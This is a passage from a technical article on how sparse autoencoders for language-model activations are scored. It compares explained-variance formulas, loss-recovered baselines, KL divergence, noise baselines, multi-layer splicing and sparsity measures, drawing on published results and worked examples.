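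Mixing the two formulas has caused at least one mistaken comparison. *StefanHex's Shortform* compared SAEs with a simple clustering method and later corrected the result, mainly because the two sets of scores used different definitions of explained variance.

Some papers also compute the share of variance explained separately for each coordinate and take the mean, as Engels and colleagues do when they predict a whole vector. A coordinate that barely varies then counts as much as one that varies a lot. Unlike the scores in the table, this average changes when the coordinate axes are rotated.

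Other researchers change the activations before scoring them. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each token's activation coordinates from that activation, then rescale each activation separately. Their FVU is therefore a fraction of the variance of the rescaled activations.

Reconstruction error also depends on which tokens are tested. Engels et al. left out the first 200 tokens of every text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. He et al. tested their SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as the training texts. Reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, even though the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55.

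### How far the formulas can disagree

To see how much these choices can matter, suppose activations have 100 coordinates. The first is 30 or −30 and each of the other 99 is 1 or −1, all with equal probability. The first coordinate has a variance of 900 and each of the others has a variance of 1, for a total of 999. An SAE that reproduces the first coordinate perfectly and outputs zero for the rest explains 900/999, or 90.1%, of the variance while missing 99 of the 100 directions.

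Adding one more coordinate that has the same value on every token, with a square of 9,001, raises the squared length of each activation from 999 to 10,000. The squared error is still 99, because the SAE can reproduce the new coordinate with its decoder bias, without using any latents. Llama Scope's formula now gives 99.0%. Under that formula, an SAE that output only the constant would score 90.0%, although its output would contain no information about the text.

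| Calculation for the same SAE | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | 90.1% |
| Not subtracting the mean, with the constant added | 99.0% |
| Averaged over the 100 varying coordinates | 1.0% |
| Subtracting the mean, with the dominant direction removed | 0% |

The third result depends on the choice of axes. Rotating them to spread the variance evenly over the 100 coordinates would make the average 90.1% as well.

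The same effect occurs in real activations, but it is milder. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) rescale every activation so that its squared coordinates average 1. For a TopK SAE with 32 active latents on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they report an MSE of 0.406 and an explained variance of 0.505. If that MSE is an average over coordinates, as the rescaling suggests, the formula that doesn't subtract the mean would give 0.594. This difference of about 0.09 is larger than the gain from doubling the active latents to 64, which raised explained variance to 0.580.

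### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) compared layers using a single SAE trained on the residual stream after every layer. They treated a token's activation at each layer as a separate training example. All layers therefore share one encoder and one decoder, and have the same number of active latents. In most of their results, 32 latents are active at a time, and the dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions.

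The MSE of this shared SAE rose with depth, which Lawson and colleagues attribute to MSE not being divided by the variance. This is the clearest evidence that raw error cannot be compared across layers, since the dictionary and the sparsity were the same at every layer. Lawson and colleagues trained the SAE to minimise FVU because minimising MSE would have favoured the layers with the largest activation norms.

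The FVU averaged over layers was 0.093 in GPT-2 small and close to that in the Pythia models, but 0.210 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.299 in Llama 3.2 3B. Each model has its own SAE, so only comparisons between layers of the same model use the same dictionary.

Sharing a dictionary could have put some layers at a disadvantage. To check, Lawson and colleagues trained single-layer SAEs on three Pythia models of 70 million to 410 million parameters. Each single-layer SAE did best on the layer it was trained on, and the shared SAE did about as well on that layer. This suggests that a layer's FVU in these models depends mostly on its activations and the sparsity setting, and little on whether the SAE was trained only on that layer. In the largest model, FVU changed sharply between the SAEs for layers 4 and 5. Massive activations starting at that depth could cause this change, but Lawson and colleagues did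 not test for them.

Even the shared SAE does not measure every layer in exactly the same way. For a single token, a latent is usually active at only one layer, so different layers use different parts of the dictionary on the same text. Over many tokens, though, most latents are active at several layers, so the dictionary does not divide cleanly into one section per layer.

Lawson and colleagues leave the last layer out of their comparison with single-layer SAEs because its activations represent only the model's next-token prediction, so their structure probably differs from that of earlier layers. The scale of the activations also affects the last layer's FVU indirectly, through a small extra term in the training loss meant to revive dead latents. That term uses squared error without dividing by the variance, so it depends on scale even though FVU does not. In the smallest Pythia model,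 the last layer's FVU was higher when more latents were dead, and they attribute this to the large scale of that layer's activations.

Lawson and colleagues also used a linear map called a *tuned lens* to convert each layer's activations into coordinates closer to the final layer's. In the smallest Pythia model, this lowered the average FVU from 0.097 to 0.030. But they measured the error in the new coordinates, which give some directions more weight and others less, so the drop may not mean a better reconstruction of the original activation. In the 410-million-parameter model, FVU fell slightly, from 0.081 to 0.073, while the damage to the model's predictions roughly doubled.

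### Equal scores can hide different errors

Two SAEs with the same FVU can fail for different reasons, and one of them may be much easier to improve. Engels and colleagues studied this with the Gemma Scope SAEs, mainly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They looked for the linear map $B$ that best predicts an SAE's error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

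If a dictionary has no latent for some direction, the SAE always omits that direction, and a linear map can recover the missing part from the activation. Errors that depend nonlinearly on the activation go into $e(x)$. Engels and colleagues fitted the linear map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE.

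At layer 20, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew from 16,000 latents to a million with the number of active latents fixed, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues attribute the part that shrinks to *absent features*, which a larger dictionary would contain. A curve fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, so they expect some linear error to remain at any width. This gives three components: absent features, the remaining linear error and nonlinear error. The boundary between the first two depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the widths anyone has trained.

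For the SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal in size. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part to see whether it contained more structure. The FVU was about 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and latents from the linear part had explanation scores about five points higher. Both differences support the split but are modest. We would expect a wider gap if the linear part consisted mostly of missing dictionary entries and the nonlinear part of something SAEs cannot learn.

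Little of the nonlinear error comes from the encoder choosing latents poorly. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed but chose the latents for each token with a slower search. This reduced total FVU by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

FVU alone doesn't show how much of an SAE's error a larger dictionary could remove. Suppose SAEs at two places both have an FVU of 0.20. At the first, absent features account for 0.15 and nonlinear error for 0.05, and at the second the shares are reversed. Training a much larger dictionary could remove most of the error at the first place but at most a quarter of it at the second.

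The mix of errors probably varies with depth. At layers 9 and 31 of the same model, the nonlinear part of the error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those layers and the trend is less certain.

### Similar scores across sites

The best argument for FVU is that it removes the difference in scale that makes MSE useless across sites, and then gives results that look sensible. Lieberum and colleagues found FVU "roughly comparable across sites" in the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models. They used the same formula, kind of SAE and text throughout, so differences in method cannot have produced the similarity.

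The SAEs left about the same share of variance unexplained at each site, but they may not have done equally well, because a weaker SAE can match a stronger one's score if its activations are easier to reconstruct. Suppose SAEs with 50 active latents leave 20% of the variance unexplained at both the attention output and the residual stream. If the best 50 fixed directions would leave 30% at the attention output and 60% at the residual stream, the attention SAE's error is a third lower than this simple method's, and the residual-stream SAE's is two thirds lower.

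The pattern may also not be general. The SAEs that Gupte and colleagues trained at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have FVUs of 0.14 for the attention output, 0.25 for the MLP output and 0.12 for the residual stream. The highest is about twice the lowest, in a model that Lieberum and colleagues also used, although the pruning and different training may account for some of the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs generally did best. They suggest that each sublayer writes only a small part of some features, which makes its output harder to reconstruct. Their formula may also have contributed, since it favours sites where the average activation vector is long.

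SAEs with similar FVUs can harm the model by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found that the residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the model's loss more than SAEs at the other sites did, even though their FVUs were similar.

### Better baselines

Subtracting the mean removes any part of the activation that is the same on every token. It is easy to do, and every comparison across layers, sites or model sizes should include it. It does little about massive activations that occur on only a few tokens.

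Removing the largest directions before scoring deals with those cases, but someone has to decide how many to remove. In the example with 100 coordinates, removing one direction lowers the score from 90.1% to 0%, and neither figure is a good summary alone. The model may depend heavily on the removed direction. Reporting both scores, as Delisle and Tan did, is safer.

Relative error is easier to picture than FVU, but for a single token it is the square root of the uncentred FVU, so a mean activation with a large norm lowers it in the same way. It is more useful to divide the error in an MLP or attention output by the norm of the residual stream, which shows how large the error is relative to everything else that later layers read. This ratio does not measure how well the SAE reconstructs its own target, so it should accompany FVU rather than replace it.

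Principal components offer a more demanding baseline than the mean. Keeping only the $k$ directions with the largest variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ gives the best possible reconstruction from $k$ fixed directions, and it leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{PC}}(k) = \frac{\sum_{j>k} \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Dividing the SAE's FVU by the FVU of the top $k$ principal components, with $k$ equal to the SAE's L0, gives the ratio of their squared errors. The total variance cancels, so a dominant direction that both methods reconstruct well has almost no effect on the ratio, however large its variance. In the example with 100 coordinates, one principal component leaves a squared error of 99, the same as the SAE. The ratio is therefore 1, and the SAE's 90.1% explained variance is no better than that of a single principal component.

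Comparing an SAE with principal components at the same number of directions favors the SAE. Principal components use the same $k$ directions for every token, while the SAE picks different latents for each one. With 32,768 latents and 50 active, the choice of latents alone can convey up to about 540 bits per token, on top of the 50 activation values. A baseline with the same number of bits could use many more principal components. An SAE that fails to beat principal components at $k$ equal to its L0 is therefore reconstructing poorly, but beating them narrowly is only weak evidence that it reconstructs well.

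Clustering sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group, so the choice can vary by token, much like an SAE with a single active latent. In StefanHex's corrected comparison, this explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs with many active latents, though less than better SAEs. Clustering after a principal-components step also did roughly as well as the basic SAEs. StefanHex counts the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. However, assigning each activation to one of a few thousand groups may be enough to score 80% at such a place, and this should change how one reads that score.

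## The loss when a reconstruction replaces the real activation

Reconstruction scores weight every direction by its variance, whether or not later layers use it. Loss scores instead measure the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, a step called splicing in. The most widely used loss score, loss recovered, does not put layers and sites on a common scale, even though a model has only one loss, because it divides the increase in loss by a quantity that can differ more than a thousandfold between two sites in the same model.

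### Splicing in a reconstruction

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the procedure as three runs of the model on the same text:

1. Run the model unchanged and record its cross-entropy loss. At each token this is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
2. Run it again, but pass every activation at the chosen site through the SAE, put the reconstruction in its place, and let the remaining layers continue from there. Record the new loss.
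3. Run it a third time with zeros in place of the activation, and record that loss too.

The effect of replacing an activation $x$ with its SAE reconstruction $\hat{x}$ depends on the site. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the SAE's error. Replacing the residual stream after a block turns $x_{\text{out}}$ into $x_{\text{out}} - e$, and later layers have no other source for whatever the SAE missed. Replacing an MLP output also subtracts an error from the stream, but that error usually has a much smaller norm, and everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream is unchanged.

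For attention, an error $e$ in the stacked vector $z$ enters the residual stream as $W_O e$. An SAE trained before $W_O$ and one trained after it therefore both affect the stream at the same point, so their effects on the loss are comparable within a layer even though their reconstruction errors are not. Zeroing the vector before $W_O$ also has the same effect as zeroing it after, apart from any bias the model adds afterwards.

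### Delta loss, KL divergence and loss recovered

*Delta loss* is the rise between the first two runs:

$$\Delta = \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}.$$

A delta loss of 0.1 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 10%, since $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$.

Delta loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the whole prediction. If $p_i$ is the original model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability after splicing, then

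$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the model gives 50% probability to the correct token, 40% to a second and 10% to a third, and splicing in the reconstruction changes these to 50%, 10% and 40%. Delta loss is zero at this token, but the KL divergence is $0.4 \ln 4 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac14 \approx 0.42$.

If the next token were drawn from the original model's own predictions, the expected delta loss would equal the KL divergence. The two are often close on human text. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives SAEBench results for a residual-stream SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, which is a delta loss of 0.11, and gives a KL divergence of 0.10.

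Delta loss is negative when a reconstruction happens to improve the predictions, but KL divergence can never fall below zero. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions gave a lower loss than the original activations. The paper attributes this to a part of the error that it calls orthogonal to the prediction, and adding that part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33. A lower loss may be welcome, but the spliced model no longer behaves like the original, so KL divergence is the better score for judging how faithful a reconstruction is.

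*Loss recovered* rescales delta loss by the damage from ablation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}.$$

The usual version takes $\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}}$ from the run that replaces activations with zeros. The mean-ablation version replaces each activation with the average activation. SAEBench reports the zero-ablation version along with a KL score, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines as one minus the ratio of the KL divergence after splicing to the KL divergence after zeroing. In the Gemma 2 2B example, zeroing gives a loss of 12.44 and a KL divergence of 10.06, so both scores round to 0.99.

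### How the zero point moves

Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, used an SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 60. Splicing it in raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, and zeroing the stream raised it above 10. If we take 10 as the ablated loss,

$$1 - \frac{3.06 - 2.88}{10 - 2.88} = 1 - \frac{0.18}{7.12} \approx 97.5\%.$$

This sounds excellent, but Conmy and Nanda did not think the SAE was particularly good, and most of its latents were dead.

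Now take an invented sublayer in the same model whose ablation raises the loss only to 3.20. An SAE there that causes the same rise of 0.18 would recover

$$1 - \frac{0.18}{3.20 - 2.88} = 1 - \frac{0.18}{0.32} \approx 44\%.$$

The spliced model predicts text equally well in both cases. The score falls by more than half only because deleting the sublayer raises the loss less than deleting the residual stream does.

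Real models show differences this large and larger. In Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which introduced the Gated SAE, there is a table of losses after zeroing each site. Subtracting Gemma-7B's ordinary loss of 2.54 gives the rise at each place:

| Layer of Gemma-7B | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
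|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.187 | 0.234 | 13.6 |
| 13 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 27.8 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 17.0 |
| 27 | 0.539 | 23.6 | 9.9 |

One percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to a loss difference of 0.00014 for the attention output at layer 13 and 0.24 for the MLP output at layer 27, about 1,700 times as much. Deleting a single sublayer is usually harmless, but at layer 27, the last layer, deleting the MLP output raises the loss more than deleting the whole residual stream. This may be because the MLP cancels massive activations, as a late MLP does in LLaMA2-7B, so deleting its output leaves them in the final output.

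Zeroing the residual stream can give a higher loss than uniform guessing. A model that gives equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens has a loss of about 12.45. Zeroing the stream after the last layer produces exactly this loss, because a zero vector gives every token the same score. Zeroing it after layer 13 gives a loss of 30.4, because the model then puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. An SAE at layer 13 that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still recover 64% of the loss. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, a Weights & Biases report on an early set of SAEs, warns that this score inflates their apparent quality for the same reason, since the ablation baseline made more sense for the MLP SAEs it was first used on.

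Mean ablation is a fairer zero point than zero ablation. An SAE with no active latents outputs only its decoder bias, which is usually near the mean activation, and it should score about 0%. Under zero ablation it often scores much higher. One SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on the MLP output at layer 6 of Gemma-7B had 0.2 active latents per token and recovered 42% of the loss. But an SAE with 0.3 active latents per token on an attention output in Pythia-2.8B scored −3.5%.

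But mean ablation can also fail as a baseline. Replacing the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B with its mean lowers the loss, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute to a difference between their data and the text Gemma was trained on. An SAE at this site whose L0 rounds to 0.0 recovered 121%. If mean ablation were the baseline, the denominator would be negative here, and an SAE that made predictions worse would score above 100%.

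Nor does mean ablation make sites comparable, since averaging away the whole stream still removes far more than averaging away one sublayer's output.

### Three sites in one model

The Gated SAE paper also gives the numbers needed to compare sites within Pythia-2.8B. The SAEs below have similar sparsity, but the residual-stream SAEs have a quarter as many latents as the others. The attention SAEs are trained on activations from before $W_O$.

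| Layer and site | L0 | Loss after zeroing | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, attention output | 64.5 | 2.013 | 0.008 | 82.0% |
| 12, MLP output | 55.7 | 2.017 | 0.008 | 84.2% |
| 12, residual stream | 52.8 | 10.656 | 0.156 | 98.2% |
| 20, attention output | 71.2 | 2.027 | 0.002 | 96.3% |
| 20, MLP output | 51.0 | 2.102 | 0.008 | 94.3% |
| 20, residual stream | 58.4 | 10.458 | 0.336 | 96.1% |

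At layer 12, the residual-stream SAE has the highest percentage of loss recovered, by 14 percentage points, but its delta loss is about 20 times that of either of the other SAEs. At layer 20, the attention and residual-stream SAEs recover almost the same percentage of loss, but their delta losses differ by a factor of about 150.

An older set of SAEs gives much the same picture. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs at every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, and tested them on about 16,000 tokens. Averaging their figures over the six layers gives:

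| Site in Pythia-70M | L0 | Explained variance | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 153 | 88% | 0.03 | 94.5% |
| MLP output | 87 | 93% | 0.11 | 93.8% |
| Residual stream | 70 | 91% | 0.48 | 94.7% |

Delta loss is about 18 times as high on the residual stream as on the attention outputs, though the attention SAEs also use twice as many latents. This difference doesn't appear in the last column, where the SAEs seem to work equally well everywhere. Explained variance also doesn't reliably indicate how much of the loss an SAE recovers. Of the 18 places, the third layer's MLP output has the highest explained variance, at 99%, but the lowest share of loss recovered, at 88%.

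### Why the Gated SAE paper kept the score

Rajamanoharan and colleagues themselves call zero ablation arguably too poor a baseline and say that normalising makes sublayers hard to compare. They still used loss recovered, as defined in earlier work at Anthropic, because the choice could not affect their conclusions. At any one site, delta loss and both versions of loss recovered are linear rescalings of one another. Each of their plots compares Gated SAEs with ordinary ones at a single site, so switching scores would change only the numbers on the vertical axis. In an online discussion, one of them also mentioned continuity with the Anthropic work and said that mean ablation is a little harder to explain because one has to specify which data the mean comes from.

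This is a good defence of the comparison they wanted to make, but it does not cover a reader who looks from one plot to the next. For such readers they published the losses before and after zeroing, which allow anyone to convert:

$$\Delta = (1 - \text{loss recovered}) \times (\text{CE}_{\text{zeroed}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}).$$

They suggest delta loss as the more informative score because it is "directly comparable" between sublayers of one model, and their later paper on JumpReLU SAEs uses it. Delta loss does have the same unit and the same zero at every site, but it measures the harm from a replacement, which is not the same as the quality of the SAE. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, an "SAE" that always output zeros on the attention output would have a delta loss of 0.014. The best real SAE they trained on the residual stream at that layer has a delta loss of 0.036, which is a worse score.

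A report needs to give both delta loss and the ablated loss. Delta loss is the rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and the ablated loss shows how large that rise is compared with the rise from ablating the activation. Some researchers would also convert delta loss into an equivalent amount of wasted training compute, which is useful mainly for comparing models of different sizes.

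### Why errors of equal size cost different amounts

A short expansion shows what the loss responds to. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For a small error $e$,

$$\Delta \approx -\,g \cdot e + \tfrac12\, e^{\top} H e.$$

The first-order term depends on the direction of the error as well as its length. Suppose the activation has two coordinates and $g = (0.5, 0.01)$. An error of $(-0.2, 0)$ raises the loss by 0.1, and an error of $(0, -0.2)$ raises it by 0.002. Both errors have a squared length of 0.04, so any reconstruction score based on squared error is the same for both. An error of $(0.2, 0)$ lowers the loss by 0.1, which is one way a reconstruction can give a lower loss than the original activation.

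Over many tokens, positive and negative first-order effects partly cancel, so the second-order term matters more. KL divergence has no first-order term, because it is at its minimum when the error is zero. For a small error $e$, it is approximately $\tfrac12 e^{\top} F e$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model is to errors in each direction. Doubling a small error therefore quadruples the KL divergence, and an error in a direction that later layers don't use adds nothing to it.

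Sites therefore differ in the norm of their errors and in $F$, which changes with depth. Later sublayers rescale the residual stream, so an error of a given norm tends to matter less where the stream's norm is large.

The expansion holds only for small errors. An exact version adds up the gradient along the whole path from the activation to its reconstruction:

$$\Delta = -\int_0^1 g(x - te) \cdot e \; dt.$$

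*How Vector, Matrix, and Tensor Representations Shape Reconstruction Error* (2026), a signal processing paper, uses this formula for any smooth measure of performance on a task. It proves that a reconstruction with a larger error performs just as well if the task is insensitive to whatever the extra error removes.

Marks and colleagues used the first-order version to estimate the effect of removing individual latents and SAE errors in Pythia-70M, then compared the estimates with the real effects. The estimates were good at most sites but too low for the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Averaging the gradient over ten points along the path, which approximates the integral, improved the estimates considerably. Sensitivities from a single gradient are thus least reliable at the start of the network, which would bias a comparison across depth.

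Larger errors may follow a different law. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) proposes that the response depends on how far a disturbance extends along privileged directions, with each distance raised to a common power $p$. When $p$ is 2, this is much like the quadratic formula. When $p$ is above 2, spreading an error of fixed length over more of these directions reduces its effect. With $p = 4$ and equal sensitivities, an error along one privileged direction contributes four times as much as an error of the same length divided equally among four.

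### Random errors of the same size

One way to allow for local sensitivity is to compare the SAE's error with a random error of the same length at the same place. Wes Gurnee did this in 2024 for GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens. Gurnee replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the activation.

Replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random substitution did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the attention output before $W_O$, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the residual-stream errors pathological. Changing only the length of the activation to match the reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not cause these errors. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation, so it did not come from errors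 building up over the text. For some tokens the reconstruction was about as harmful as random noise, and for others it was far worse.

Gurnee suggested several explanations, including that the random errors were too easy a baseline. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions and later layers use only 500 of them. Random noise puts about half its squared length into the unused dimensions, where it has no effect. An SAE's error lies mostly in dimensions where activations vary, so under the quadratic formula it would raise the loss about twice as much as random noise of the same length, without being unusual.

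Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They set the direction of the noise to the difference between either two real activations or two random ones generated with the same mean and covariance. The KL divergence from either kind of noise was generally close to that from the SAE's reconstruction, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs of every sparsity. Other layers still differed considerably, and they do not explain why.

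The noise was designed carefully because an earlier baseline had moved each activation towards another random one. That direction contains the negative of the original activation, so moving along it partly deletes the original. This changed the output more than noise computed without the original did. A baseline can therefore disturb the output too much as well as too little.

So most of the original finding seems to be about the noise. But SAE errors are not random. Engels and colleagues report in their published summary that a linear function of the activation predicts over 90% of the variation in the length of the error, and that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 responds more to disturbances that point towards real activations than to random ones. Mixtures of SAE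 latents did not fully reproduce this effect, even when they matched some of the latents' statistics.

Noise has one clear advantage over ablation as a local baseline, because it can be about the same size as the SAE's error and passes through the same later layers. If the noise has the same covariance as real activations, the ratio of the two loss increases is a reasonable check for unusually harmful errors. Isotropic noise, which points in all directions equally, is a poor choice for comparing sites, because more of it falls in directions the activations don't use at sites where they occupy fewer dimensions.

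Even with a well-chosen noise baseline, the ratio does not measure overall quality. An SAE that misses half the activation gets a ratio of 1 if its error is no worse than noise of the same length. The ratio can also depend on the size of the error. Lee and Heimersheim found that KL divergence typically stays low for small disturbances and then rises roughly linearly, so two SAEs whose errors have the same direction but different lengths can get different ratios.

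SAEs trained end to end learn to keep the model's predictions unchanged instead of only reconstructing the activation. Their errors are large but cause little KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim extended these errors further in the same direction, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is 82.

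*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used another random baseline, training SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. These did only modestly worse than fully trained SAEs on the cross-entropy and KL scores. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random start matched ordinary ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. A high loss score at any site is therefore little evidence that the dictionary's directions are meaningful.

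### Replacing several layers at once

Researchers who use SAEs to study a whole computation need to replace activations at several places together. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, examined this for the residual stream. Much of the stream at one layer is carried forward from earlier layers, so separate SAEs spend part of their dictionaries on the same information. Their residualized SAEs avoid this by learning only what is new. For two selected layers, they fit a linear map with a constant term that predicts the later activation $h_2$ from the earlier one $h_1$, and train the later SAE on the remainder:

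$$r = h_2 - (A h_1 + c), \qquad \hat{h}_2 = A \hat{h}_1 + c + \hat{r}.$$

One experiment used SAEs trained at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 latents and between 40 and 320 of them active. Residualized SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance in the original activations, and ordinary ones explained 82–90%. Yet the residualized SAEs gave a lower loss than the ordinary ones when all four layers used reconstructions computed from clean activations (*teacher forcing*). With 320 active latents, that loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

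The teacher-forced result cannot show how errors at different layers interact when activations at several layers are replaced together. Replacing the residual stream at every token overwrites the effects of earlier replacements on it. Later layers then depend only on the reconstruction at layer 18, which under teacher forcing is computed from clean activations. The result is still a good example of explained variance and loss leading to different conclusions.

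In the *online* test, each SAE receives activations that the earlier replacements have already changed. In Pythia, residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents, and ordinary SAEs did better at the sparsest settings. In Gemma 2 9B, with four to seven layers replaced and 160 active latents, the delta loss was 0.74–1.09 for residualized SAEs and 1.59–2.37 for ordinary ones.

Poduval and colleagues conclude that residualizing shifts the dictionary towards directions that the next layers use. That would fit the sensitivity argument, but they did not measure sensitivity directly. The comparison also favours their method at later layers, even when every SAE has the same number of active latents, because a residualized reconstruction draws on several SAEs. At the fourth selected layer, it uses the active latents of all four SAEs, while an ordinary reconstruction uses those of only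 one.

The same experiments show how badly scores from clean activations can predict joint replacement. For residualized SAEs in Gemma 2 9B, the teacher-forced delta loss was at most 0.058, and the online figure was at least 0.743, more than twelve times as much. Adding up the damage from single layers doesn't work either. Poduval and colleagues define *overinteraction* as the joint delta loss minus the sum of the delta losses from replacing each layer alone:

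$$\text{OI} = \Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_{\ell} \Delta_{\ell}.$$

If replacing the activations at either of two layers alone raises the loss by 0.3, and replacing both raises it by 0.45, the overinteraction is −0.15. Ordinary SAEs in Pythia had large negative overinteraction, especially when few latents were active, so the sum of the separate increases greatly overstated the combined increase. For residualized SAEs with 80 or more active latents, overinteraction was much closer to zero. Some overlap is expected on the residual stream because a later SAE cannot lose information that an earlier one has already removed.

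Sublayer outputs should behave differently, because each spliced attention or MLP output adds its own error to the stream and no later splice overwrites it. These errors can therefore accumulate across many sublayers, although each usually adds little loss on its own. Marks and colleagues provide a rough comparison from circuits, which are small sets of latents and error terms that account for a behaviour. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. This matches the ordering for single-site delta loss, but the test covered only subject-verb agreement in a very small model.

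Latents at a single site also interact, and reconstruction error barely predicts these interactions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B on three simple language tasks to test how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect. A direct measure of the effects' failure to combine had rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.43 with errors in predicting the model's behaviour. The correlations for reconstruction error, measured as FVU, ranged from −0.11 to 0.03.

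## How many latents are active: what a sparsity figure means at different sites

Every reconstruction or loss score depends on how many latents the SAE could use, so papers report L0 next to it. A latent counts as active on a token if its activation is above zero, so for an SAE with $M$ latents,

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) > 0]\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$, meaning the share of tokens on which it is active. An L0 of 50 can come from 50 latents that are always on, or from 50,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

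The average also hides differences between tokens. A TopK SAE with $k = 50$ uses 50 latents on every token, while a JumpReLU SAE with the same L0 might use 20 on half the tokens and 80 on the rest. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that varies the count by design, using more latents when a linear probe on the activation estimates that the text is more complex.

L0 can also change between training and use. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens during training and switches to fixed thresholds afterwards. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one such tool with a budget of 360 latents per token, spread over the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B, but with the thresholds it used only 289. The usual procedure sets thresholds too high, especially for rare latents, because it estimates each one only from batches in which its latent fired.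 L0 should therefore be measured in the same test run as the fidelity score beside it.

### Shares of width and dimension

Dividing L0 by the dictionary width gives how often the average latent fires. If 50 latents are active, that is 0.31% of a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.005% of one of 1,048,576. This frequency is a poor measure of simplicity, because adding latents that never fire lowers it without changing the reconstruction.

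Dividing the number of active latents by the number of dimensions in the activation is more informative. Fifty latents are 6.5% of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small and 1.2% of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, SAEs with 512 active latents were worse at detecting known concepts than sparser ones.

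Within one model, this ratio is the same for the residual stream and for the outputs added to it, even when their variance is spread over different numbers of dimensions. Dividing by effective rank instead accounts for that difference, but the result depends on the formula used for effective rank. With the effective ranks that Wang and colleagues measured at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, 50 active latents are 1.4% of the residual stream's effective dimensions and 2.0% of the attention output's.

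### Counting bits

One can also treat an SAE as a code. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the decoder, and the sender transmits the active latents for each token. The message has to identify which $k$ of the $M$ latents are active and give a coefficient for each. With $B$ bits per coefficient, the cost is about

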